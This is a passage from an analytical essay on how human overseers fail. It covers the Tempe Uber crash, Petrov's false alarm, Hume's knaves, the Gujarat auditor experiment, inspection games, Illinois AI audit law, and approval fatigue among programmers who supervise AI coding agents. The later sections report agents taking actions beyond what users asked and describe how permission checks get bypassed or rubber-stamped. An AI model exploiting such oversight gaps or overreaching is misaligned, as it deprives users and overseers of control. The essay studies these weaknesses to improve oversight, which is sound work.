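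The Tempe crash shows how unevenly blame can fall. The NTSB blamed both Uber and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, but only Vasquez faced a criminal penalty. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. She is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road and braked.

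Green (2022), who studies government algorithms, similarly argues that rules requiring human oversight let agencies and their vendors "shirk accountability", since both can blame the person who approved the result.

One reply is that overseers take more care when they know they will have to answer for the outcome. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors than students who did not. However, the students had reliable gauges to check the computer against, and accountability made them use those gauges. It would do little for an adviser who has only 20 seconds per question.

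It also matters which decisions an overseer must answer for. Suppose a Polish adviser believes with probability p that a profile is wrong. Correcting a wrong profile is worth V to her, typing the justification costs her c, and she expects a reproach that costs her B if she changes a profile that was right. She will change it if

p × V > c + (1 − p) × B

With invented values of V = 10, c = 3 and B = 20, she must be about 77% sure before she acts. If her supervisor also checked the profiles she had accepted and blamed her just as much for the wrong ones, the threshold would fall to 46%. If he stopped blaming her for honest mistakes of either kind, it would fall to 30%.

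The reply is right that responsibility can make overseers more careful, but under the Polish arrangement an adviser risked blame mainly for disagreeing. Responsibility also doesn't have to involve punishment. At NUMMI the sign showed which station had called for help, so everyone could tell who had pulled the cord, but managers had promised to treat pulling it as part of the worker's job.

### Stanislav Petrov

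Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to report an attack to his superiors, so that they could decide whether to retaliate before the missiles arrived.

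He told them it was a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the chances were about even. He reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles instead of five. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

If his role was to relay whatever the computers reported, he disobeyed, but if it was to judge whether the report was credible, he did his job under extreme pressure. It would be odd to assign an experienced engineer to that post only to repeat what was on a screen, though popular accounts usually assume that he disobeyed.

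His doubt was reasonable. If the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000, an alarm would be genuine only about 1% of the time, even if the satellites never missed a real attack. These figures are invented, and someone who thought war much more likely in the tense autumn of 1983 would reach a higher percentage. But an officer who is forbidden to judge the alarm cannot reason this way.

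There is a serious case against giving him that freedom, because an officer who can dismiss a false alarm can also dismiss a real one. People remember Petrov because he was right, but a military planner who relied on early warning would not want its value to depend on a lieutenant colonel's intuition. Petrov said his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to obey orders, and he believed others on that shift would have reported an attack.

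A compromise would be to require the duty officer to pass on every alarm but let him attach his own assessment. His superiors would then have the signal and his reasons for doubting it. This seems the better rule for most oversight roles, because it lets overseers express doubts without letting them suppress information. It is less clearly better for Petrov's. Three weeks earlier the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, its leaders feared a surprise attack, and they would have had only minutes to weigh an alarm against an officer's doubts. His flat statement that the alarm was false gave them less to misread. But they would probably have waited for radar confirmation anyway, and Russian officials have since insisted that no single officer's report could have started a war.

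A specification should therefore allow an overseer to disbelieve the machine, particularly when acting on a false alarm would be irreversible. But the designer cannot count that freedom as a safeguard, because its protection that night depended on the judgement of the man who happened to be on duty.

Overseers must also be able to use their discretion without fear of punishment. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. He explained that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. Any colleague who heard about the reprimand had one more reason to relay the next alarm without comment.

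## Whether the overseer wants to intervene

An overseer who notices a fault and is free to act on it may still prefer to let it pass, even if nobody has made a threat. An auditor may want the factory she inspects to hire her again. A bank clerk may think a lending program treats women unfairly but also believe it makes money for his employer.

A designer can look for overseers of good character or arrange the role so that their character matters less. The second approach has a long history in political thought.

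### Knights and knaves

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, endorses a maxim from earlier political writers that anyone who designs a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave, with no aim except his private interest. Otherwise citizens have only the goodwill of their rulers to protect them, which Hume calls "no security at all".

Hume did not believe that everyone is a knave, and he thought it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but "false in fact". He explained this by the way people behave in groups. Concern for honour restrains individuals, but party members can count on their party's approval for whatever serves it, and they soon learn to ignore their opponents. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest sways most of its members, it acts as though none of them cared about the public.

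A designer who follows Hume's maxim deliberately assumes worse behaviour than he expects, so that if he is wrong about people, the error is on the safe side. Relying on a rule such as "the operator shall remain attentive" does the opposite, because it assumes better behaviour than the designer has evidence for.

Hume's own example shows how hard it is to apply the maxim consistently. He thought the House of Commons had enough power to take over the whole British constitution. It didn't, he argued, because the Crown could offer its members well-paid posts, which gave most of them a private interest in leaving the Crown's powers alone. But he added that the Crown needed help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house", so the safeguard he described depended partly on members who weren't knaves.

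Le Grand's *Knights, knaves or pawns?* (1997) applied Hume's vocabulary to the British welfare state. Knights are public-spirited, knaves are self-interested, and pawns passively take what the state gives them. In Le Grand's view, policymakers once treated the people who financed and ran public services as knights and those who used them as pawns. By the 1990s they treated everyone as a knave, and designed services around competition and regulation. Since neither set of beliefs rested on evidence, he expected the new policies to fail as often as the old ones. He called for "robust" policies that do not depend on any simple view of human behaviour.

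Le Grand's 2003 book added a fourth piece, the queen, who makes her own choices. A critical notice of the book, *Should Citizens of a Welfare State Be Transformed into “Queens”?* (2005), explains that knights and knaves differ in their motives, while pawns and queens differ in how much control they have. A Polish job-centre adviser with five minutes for each interview could therefore be both a knight and a pawn. The notice also points out that Le Grand's knaves need not break any law. Their self-interest covers whatever they care about, so an overseer who overlooks a fault because she wants to get home on time is a knave.

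Historians have criticised the story of a change from knights to knaves as too neat. John Welshman has pointed out that officials after the war were concerned with "problem families", whose poverty they blamed on the families' own conduct, so they did not see the poor as pawns. Ministers did not rely on doctors to be knights either. Aneurin Bevan, who founded the National Health Service, reputedly said that he had won over the hospital consultants by stuffing their mouths with gold. This criticism weakens Le Grand's history more than his recommendation. If policymakers have always held mixed and untested beliefs about motives, they have as much reason as ever to prefer policies that work whichever of several beliefs is true.

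A *robust role*, by analogy, still protects people when its holder is less attentive, able or well-meaning than the designers hoped.

### Auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much an overseer's reports depend on who chooses and pays her. From 1996 the state's High Court required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its emissions and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

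The court had foreseen that this might corrupt the audits. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for an inaccurate report. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit. They estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

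The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half for a new arrangement, which ran through 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings.
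- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the study, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the usual system. Auditors there had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little notice. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied, compared with about 5% under the new arrangement.

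Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, and they too reported higher pollution at plants under the new arrangement, so the result is hard to attribute to more honest firms joining the scheme. The finding also suggests a limit to Le Grand's categories, because the same firm behaved like a knave at some plants and more like a knight at others.

Plants in the new arrangement cut their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where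 it was less than one and a half times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few plants under the usual system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They considered the extreme readings genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

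The experiment also can't show how much each part of the arrangement contributed, because every plant under the arrangement received all of them. The researchers think the parts depend on one another. If the regulator had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money and invented readings as before. If it had only repeated some readings, auditors would still have gained customers by being lenient. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also caution that the engineers who check the auditors might start to collude with them if the scheme ran longer than two years.

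### The inspection game

The engineers in Gujarat checked a fixed share of readings because the researchers had arranged it. An overseer who decides for herself when to look might look only when she expects to find something. Game theorists model this situation as the *inspection game*.

A factory owner chooses whether to break a rule, and an inspector chooses whether to look, neither knowing the other's choice. The owner gains 2 by breaking the rule but is penalised 8 if the inspector looks. The inspector loses 1 by looking and gains 10 if she catches a violation.

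No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always looked, the owner would obey. She would then have no reason to look, so she would stop, and he would start breaking the rule again. The only stable outcome is one in which both are unpredictable, and each is indifferent between their two options. If she looks with probability p and he violates with probability q, this requires

2 − 8p = 0, so p = 25%

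10q − 1 = 0, so q = 10%

Suppose a government doubles the penalty to 16. The owner is indifferent when 2 − 16p = 0, so inspections fall to 12.5%. Violations stay at 10% because the penalty does not appear in the inspector's equation. The heavier penalty briefly deters owners, but the inspector then finds fewer violations and inspects less often, and violations return to 10%. To reduce them, the government would have to change the inspector's payoffs. If catching a violation earned her 20, or if inspecting cost her only 0.5, violations would fall to 5%.

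The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989 by arguing that heavier penalties may not reduce crime. Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker tested the theory in two laboratory experiments in 2009. Participants who could inspect did so less when the penalty was heavier, as the theory predicts. But heavier penalties also reduced violations, contrary to the theory. Rauhut and Junker suggested that people do not reason as far ahead about one another as the theory requires.

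William Bianco and Peter Ordeshook objected to Tsebelis on other grounds. Inspectors and the people they inspect usually meet many times, so a model of two players who meet once leaves out reputation and the threat of future inspections. An organisation can also announce an inspection rate and keep to it. At a rate of 30%, an owner who breaks the rule can expect a payoff of 2 − 8 × 0.30 = −0.4, so he obeys. Doubling the penalty would then let the organisation halve its inspections without losing deterrence.

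If such a commitment works, however, the inspector loses 1 each time she looks and never catches anyone, so doing her job leaves her worse off unless her employer pays her to look. In Gujarat, the researchers announced the 20% rate and commissioned the checks themselves, so the engineers did not need to find false readings to make their work worthwhile.

The problem is worse for an overseer of a machine. Most machines do not become more faulty when nobody is watching, so a rise in faults will not give her a reason to start checking again. Checking an output costs her 1, and if 1% of outputs are faulty, a reward of 10 for each fault caught is worth only 0.1 per output on average. The reward would have to exceed 100 to make checking worthwhile, and one that large would give her a reason to report faults that don't exist. Her employer would do better to pay her for checking and occasionally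 plant known faults to test whether she does.

### What distrust can cost

Planting faults shows an overseer that her employer doesn't simply trust her. The economist Samuel Bowles argued in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that rules designed for selfish people can make people more selfish. He collected evidence that incentives can replace people's existing goodwill, although economists often assume that incentives add to it.

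The best-known evidence comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied in a paper published in 2000. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about 3 dollars, for parents more than ten minutes late. Late collections rose to nearly twice their earlier rate. The centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later, but parents kept arriving late as often as they had under it.

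The fine may have turned an obligation to the teacher into a service that parents could buy. Or a fine of 3 dollars may have led them to believe that lateness was less serious than they had thought. Either would explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended. A fine of 100 dollars would almost certainly have made parents punctual, so the study is better evidence against small penalties than against penalties in general.

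Bowles also describes firefighters in Boston, whose post is closer to an oversight role. In December 2001 the fire commissioner replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year and said he would dock the pay of anyone who exceeded it. The firefighters claimed 13,431 sick days over the following year, up from 6,432 the year before. Some presumably treated the 15 days as an entitlement. The example covers only one department and has no comparison group, and the commissioner made relations worse by cancelling holiday bonuses when many firefighters called in sick at Christmas.

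Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether people give less when they are distrusted. In an experiment that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006, one participant decided how much money to pass to another, who could first set a minimum. Most participants passed less when the other had set one. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 476 people in 2012 and found only small effects of this kind.

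A designer therefore has to weigh the goodwill that checks may destroy against the bad conduct they prevent. In an invented example, a public-spirited overseer stops 70% of faults if her employer leaves her alone, but only 60% if its checks offend her. A self-interested one stops 10% if left alone and 50% if checked.

| Share of overseers who are public-spirited | Faults stopped without checks | Faults stopped with checks |
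|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 64% | 59% |
| 50% | 40% | 55% |
| 0% | 10% | 50% |

Checks do harm on average if more than 80% of overseers are public-spirited, so an employer who is sure of this should do without them. But if an employer believes the share is 90% when it is really 50%, omitting checks lowers performance by 15 percentage points, whereas using them would have lowered it by only 5 if the belief had been right. The role with checks is more robust, since its performance varies only between 50% and 60%.

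Overseers may feel less insulted by checks that come with the post and apply to everyone who holds it. The legal scholar Johann Laux has proposed this approach for people who oversee AI, under the name *institutionalised distrust*. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust a democracy because its elections, courts and divided powers are there in case officials abuse their positions. Litigants can appeal against any judge, for example, so no judge need take the right of appeal as an insult.

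Laux derives several design principles from this. Organisations should justify an oversight arrangement with evidence that it works, publish how it operates, and let affected people appeal. They should also limit each institution's powers, have groups make important decisions, and rotate auditors so that they don't come to depend on one client. He accepts that the principles can conflict. For example, a company that replaces its auditor every two years loses each one just as she has learned how its systems work.

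Laux proposes these changes but does not claim to have measured their effect. The Gujarat audits are a reason for caution about rotation in particular. False reports were common there even though the court had limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant. A lenient auditor could still expect other plants to hire her.

### Loyalty to an employer

Paying an overseer differently may not help if she is acting for her employer rather than for herself. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this possibility at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

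The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a timed addition test and decided how much of a loan to repay. Human resources professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well on the test, and banking professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had repaid more. About a third of the professionals decided alone, a third had advice from a "generic" program that took gender and nationality into account, and a third had advice from a "fair" program that ignored both. The generic program strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

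The professionals followed the generic program as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic program might lead them to discriminate. Their oversight did not prevent the discrimination it recommended. Advice from the fair program reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and they sometimes made decisions worse by overriding the fair program to suit those preferences.

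The results do not show why people followed the generic program. Some may have favoured the same kinds of applicant, and others may have trusted it to pick the applicant who would earn them more. In the researchers' tests, it predicted about 91% of outcomes correctly, compared with 84% for the fair program.

Interviews and small workshops provided some evidence about motives. When the two conflicted, participants put the company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. This finding comes from only 13 volunteers, so it is weaker than the size of the experiment might suggest, but it agrees with Hume's remark about groups. Someone who accepts an unfair recommendation for the good of the bank gains little personally and can expect her colleagues to approve.

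Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing this guidance, along with data that would let people see the biases in their own decisions. Both would help an overseer who wants to be fair but is unsure how. But if she believes her employer would rather have the money, guidance on fairness will not change her mind unless the employer also says it accepts the cost.

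### Auditors of AI developers

Several proposals and laws now assign outside overseers to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These overseers have a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them, as plants did in Gujarat.

In 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require such audits when it enacted SB 315. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must retain an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, and assesses whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published.

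Illinois law addresses some of the auditor's motives. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, says the audit fee is exempt but may not depend on the result. An auditor therefore can't earn a bonus for a favourable report, but she can still hope the developer will hire her again next year.

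The developer must publish a high-level summary of the report within 30 days. However, DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report, which the developer only has to keep while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. In this respect the law is weaker than the system that failed in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, usual system | Gujarat, experiment | Illinois |
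|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer |
| Who receives the full report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer |

The last row matters because the dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up when an honest report exposed them to penalties. Illinois officials might still obtain a full audit report through an investigation or a lawsuit, but they would need a reason to start one, and that reason may be in the report itself.

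Auditors of AI developers may also depend more on each client. If an auditor has n equally valuable clients, loses any client she criticises, and loses all of them if someone exposes a false report, then she earns more by being honest only when the chance of exposure is greater than 1/n. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, which would put this threshold at about 7%. For a specialist firm with three AI developers as its only clients, it would be 33%. A large accounting firm with many other clients has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can discipline auditors in a market with few firms, but add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without a regulator.

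California legislators have considered a different kind of check on auditors. AB 1405, in the version debated in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take complaints. This would raise the chance of exposure, but only if somebody outside the developer knew enough to complain. It would not change who chooses the auditor or who pays them.

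The remaining arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The law does not enforce it. Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to accepting *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

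Someone who works inside the company can see much more than an auditor who visits once a year. She may notice that engineers have skipped a test, which would not appear in any written report. But she sees the same engineers every day and depends on their cooperation, and in time she may start to treat their deadlines as her own. Auditors in Gujarat spent only about three days a year at each plant, so the experiment gives little reason to think that better pay arrangements would keep her from doing so. Since the pledges are voluntary, a company could also stop working with an evaluator it found too critical, unless it had committed in advance not to.

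A legislature could copy most of the Gujarat arrangement. A public agency would assign auditors and evaluators at random, pay them from a levy on all developers, and send a second team to repeat a sample of their tests. With only a few qualified firms, the agency would have fewer to draw from. A new auditor would also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

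The repeat readings would be harder to copy in an AI audit. Any competent engineer can measure the particles in a chimney again and expect a similar number. A second team can likewise rerun a test of whether a model will help someone write malicious software. But much of an AI audit concerns whether the developer's precautions are adequate, and two honest experts may disagree about that. An agency that paid auditors for agreeing with the second team would encourage them to guess that team's opinion. It could instead pay for accuracy on repeatable tests and pay a flat fee for judgements.

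Developers could reasonably object that a full report contains security details, and that each additional copy makes those details easier to steal. The agency could address most of this concern by reading the report on the developer's premises.

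## How overseers of AI agents change with use

Designers who test whether an overseer notices faults and acts on them usually do so in a trial or in the first weeks of the job. The safety assessment may then rely on the result for years, even if the overseer's attention declines as it did in the invented control room. *AI agents* are programs that carry out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Their overseers may change sooner, because an agent can ask them for dozens of decisions in an hour.

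A programmer who reviews an AI agent's commands may start to approve more and object less for several reasons that look much the same from outside. She may react less to each request because she has seen so many like it, which is *habituation*. She may check less because the agent has rarely made a mistake, which is *learned trust* and can turn into complacency. She may read every command as carefully as ever but miss what is wrong with it, because she has stopped writing such commands herself and has lost the skill. Or she may not have changed at all, but have twice as much to review in the same hour. These causes need different remedies. A day off may cure habituation but won't restore a lost skill, and training won't give her more time.

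### How a coding agent asks for permission

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers. Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. The agent reads the relevant files and works out a change. Before it edits a file or runs a command, the program pauses and shows her the next step. She can allow it once, allow that kind of step from now on, or refuse. If she allows it, the agent acts and reads the result, and the program may soon pause again. Under the default settings that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes, every file edit and shell command needed her approval.

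Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person using an agent is routinely also the person who is supposed to stop it. A user who wants a test fixed therefore delays her own work each time she refuses the agent permission to act.

An approval request often shows the user a command without showing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Such uninformative requests played a part in 31 of the reports, and in 80 the user had turned approval requests off.

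Users often turn off an agent's permission requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 62% had at some point bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

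### Habituation

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence, even if they don't decide to. In 2018 Anthony Vance and colleagues reported that when people saw computer security warnings over a working week, their attention to the warnings fell within each day and recovered only partly by the next, as measured by eye tracking and brain scans. In a separate three-week field experiment, people heeded warnings on their phones less often over time, but the decline was smaller for warnings that kept changing their appearance.

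AI companies call the same problem *approval fatigue*. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the search company Perplexity describe it as a core vulnerability of agents that ask before acting.

The approval rate is the figure people usually quote for how overseers change with use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put it at 93% of requests, and Anthropic later gave 97%. Neither figure shows much by itself, because most requests are harmless and a careful overseer would approve them too. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users who now catch about one in seven of these began to catch them all, the approval rate would fall only from 97% to about 96.9%.

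A better test is to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

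The decline fits habituation, but it accounts for only a minority of the misses. Five in six testers approved the command even when they were fresh. Some had probably formed the habit at work long before the study. Others may not have cared, since nothing of theirs could break in the test environment. Anthropic also doesn't report whether the command appeared at random times, so testers who had answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful to begin with. Independent replication would be useful, because the company was comparing human approval with an automated check that it was about to make the default.

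Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found much better performance under different conditions. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, such as payments and emails, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately stopped about 60% of those seven.

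Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, so they had little time to habituate. Seven of the 18 actions were also bad, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. The luggage experiments showed that even rested people find rare targets harder to catch. Yan also described each action in plain language. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%, and fatigue may not be the largest factor.

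Another group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was about to act. This group stopped only about 40% of the excessive actions. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

A rule that lets an agent act without asking can do more harm. Habituation partly wears off overnight, but if a tired programmer clicks "don't ask again" in the evening, the approval still applies the next morning. For this reason, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

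### Learned trust

An overseer who checks less after a long run of good results may be reasoning correctly. Suppose she begins with no opinion about how often an agent makes mistakes, and its first 98 changes are all sound. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, then puts the chance that the next change is faulty at 1/(98 + 2), or 1%. If a check takes c minutes, a fault has probability p, and a missed fault costs her L minutes of repairs, checking is worthwhile when

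p × L > c

If the chance of a fault (p) is 1% and a check takes two minutes (c), the overseer should check only when a missed fault would set her back more than 200 minutes. For most small edits it wouldn't, so she can reasonably let them through unchecked.

This trust can mislead her when she applies it to a different kind of step. A command that deletes a customer database may take weeks to undo, and 98 sound edits to test files are little evidence of how often the agent gets such commands wrong. The formula also works only if she would have recognised any fault. Suppose the agent gets 2% of its changes wrong and she recognises half of the mistakes she reads. If she reads every change, she notices one mistake in every 100 changes. If she reads only one change in four, she notices one in every 400. The agent then seems four times as reliable, and her trust grows because she is checking less.

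Experiments that Nicolas Spatola describes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) fit this account. Over time, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. So the same person can pass a test of alertness in the first week and fail it later because the system has performed well in between. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

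### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Programmers hand over more control as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In each *turn*, the period from when the agent starts work until it stops, they interrupted about 9% of the time, compared with about 5% for new users.

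Anthropic believes that users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. In its view, new users approve each step and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that laws should not require a person to approve every action, since that would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

The argument has some force, because a programmer who follows the agent's work and stops it twice for good reasons is a better overseer than one who clicks through 50 requests. But the interruption rate is a poor measure of whether she is catching anything dangerous, because people who interrupt, though attentive, are mostly checking whether they are getting the program they want. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%),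 followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Others interrupted because they had what they needed or had changed their minds.

Part of the rise in interruptions may also come from users expressing the same objections differently. A new user who dislikes a step can refuse the approval request, but someone who has turned those requests off can only interrupt. And a turn without pauses for approval contains more work, which gives users more chances to interrupt.

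The figures may not show that people change with use. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Users that heavy may have preferred from the start to let the agent run. Anthropic adds that heavy users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings steer newcomers toward approving each step.

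The choice between watching an agent and approving its steps depends mostly on whether the programmer can undo them. She can reverse a bad edit to a file a minute later, so catching it late does little harm, but she cannot recover an email sent to a customer by interrupting the agent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, which favours watching for the great majority of actions. She still has to decide on the irreversible ones before the agent takes them.

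Some practitioners already divide their attention in this way. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering it. Salerno and colleagues found that people moved between setting limits, watching and reviewing according to the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they had. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai keeps three or four sessions going at once and checks on them when he needs to, so while he watches one agent, nobody is watching the other two or three. He goes back to reviewing each step by hand when the work affects other teams, which is sensible provided he recognises that work in advance.

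### Loss of skill

Bainbridge expected operators to lose the skills they no longer used. The study that people now cite most often for this, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, used data from four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to point out possible polyps during colonoscopies. The doctors then used the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare their unaided performance before and after it was introduced.

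In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the software. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study can't establish that the doctors lost skill, though such a loss would be alarming. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The doctors were also busier in the later period, since the study includes 1,382 examinations from that period, with and without AI, against 795 from the earlier one. Something else seems to have changed too, because the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the software switched on. That is below their earlier unaided rate, although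 trials of such software have usually found that it raises detection. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Doctors used to seeing a box around each polyp may instead have searched less actively on days without the boxes. That would harm patients as much as a lost skill while it lasted, but it might pass after a few weeks of unaided work.

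Mitchell and colleagues make the general claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on automation research since Bainbridge, early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show weaker connections in brain activity, and programmers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. The essay writers and programmers were using AI to do a task, so that evidence concerns users more than overseers. The difference matters little for coding agents, because the user and the overseer are usually the same person, but it matters more for a safety officer who never did the agent's job and so has no skill at it to lose.

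They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that someone using a search engine judges results, whereas someone overseeing an agent has to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. This explains why overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Whether or not people can learn, the proposed remedy is worth having. Overseers would regularly do the underlying task without AI, which would maintain their skill and show their employer whether it has declined.

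### Growing workload

A heavy workload can ruin oversight even if the overseer doesn't change. If an agent makes 100 requests an hour and she does nothing else, she has 36 seconds for each. She can do better by spending ten seconds on each of 90 routine requests, which leaves four and a half minutes for each of the other ten. But she must tell in ten seconds which requests are routine, and a second agent making the same number of requests would cut her time for each difficult one to 90 seconds.

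The best evidence on workload comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technical chief asked for output per engineer to double within a year. The study counted *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared program that a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts, or *merges*, them.

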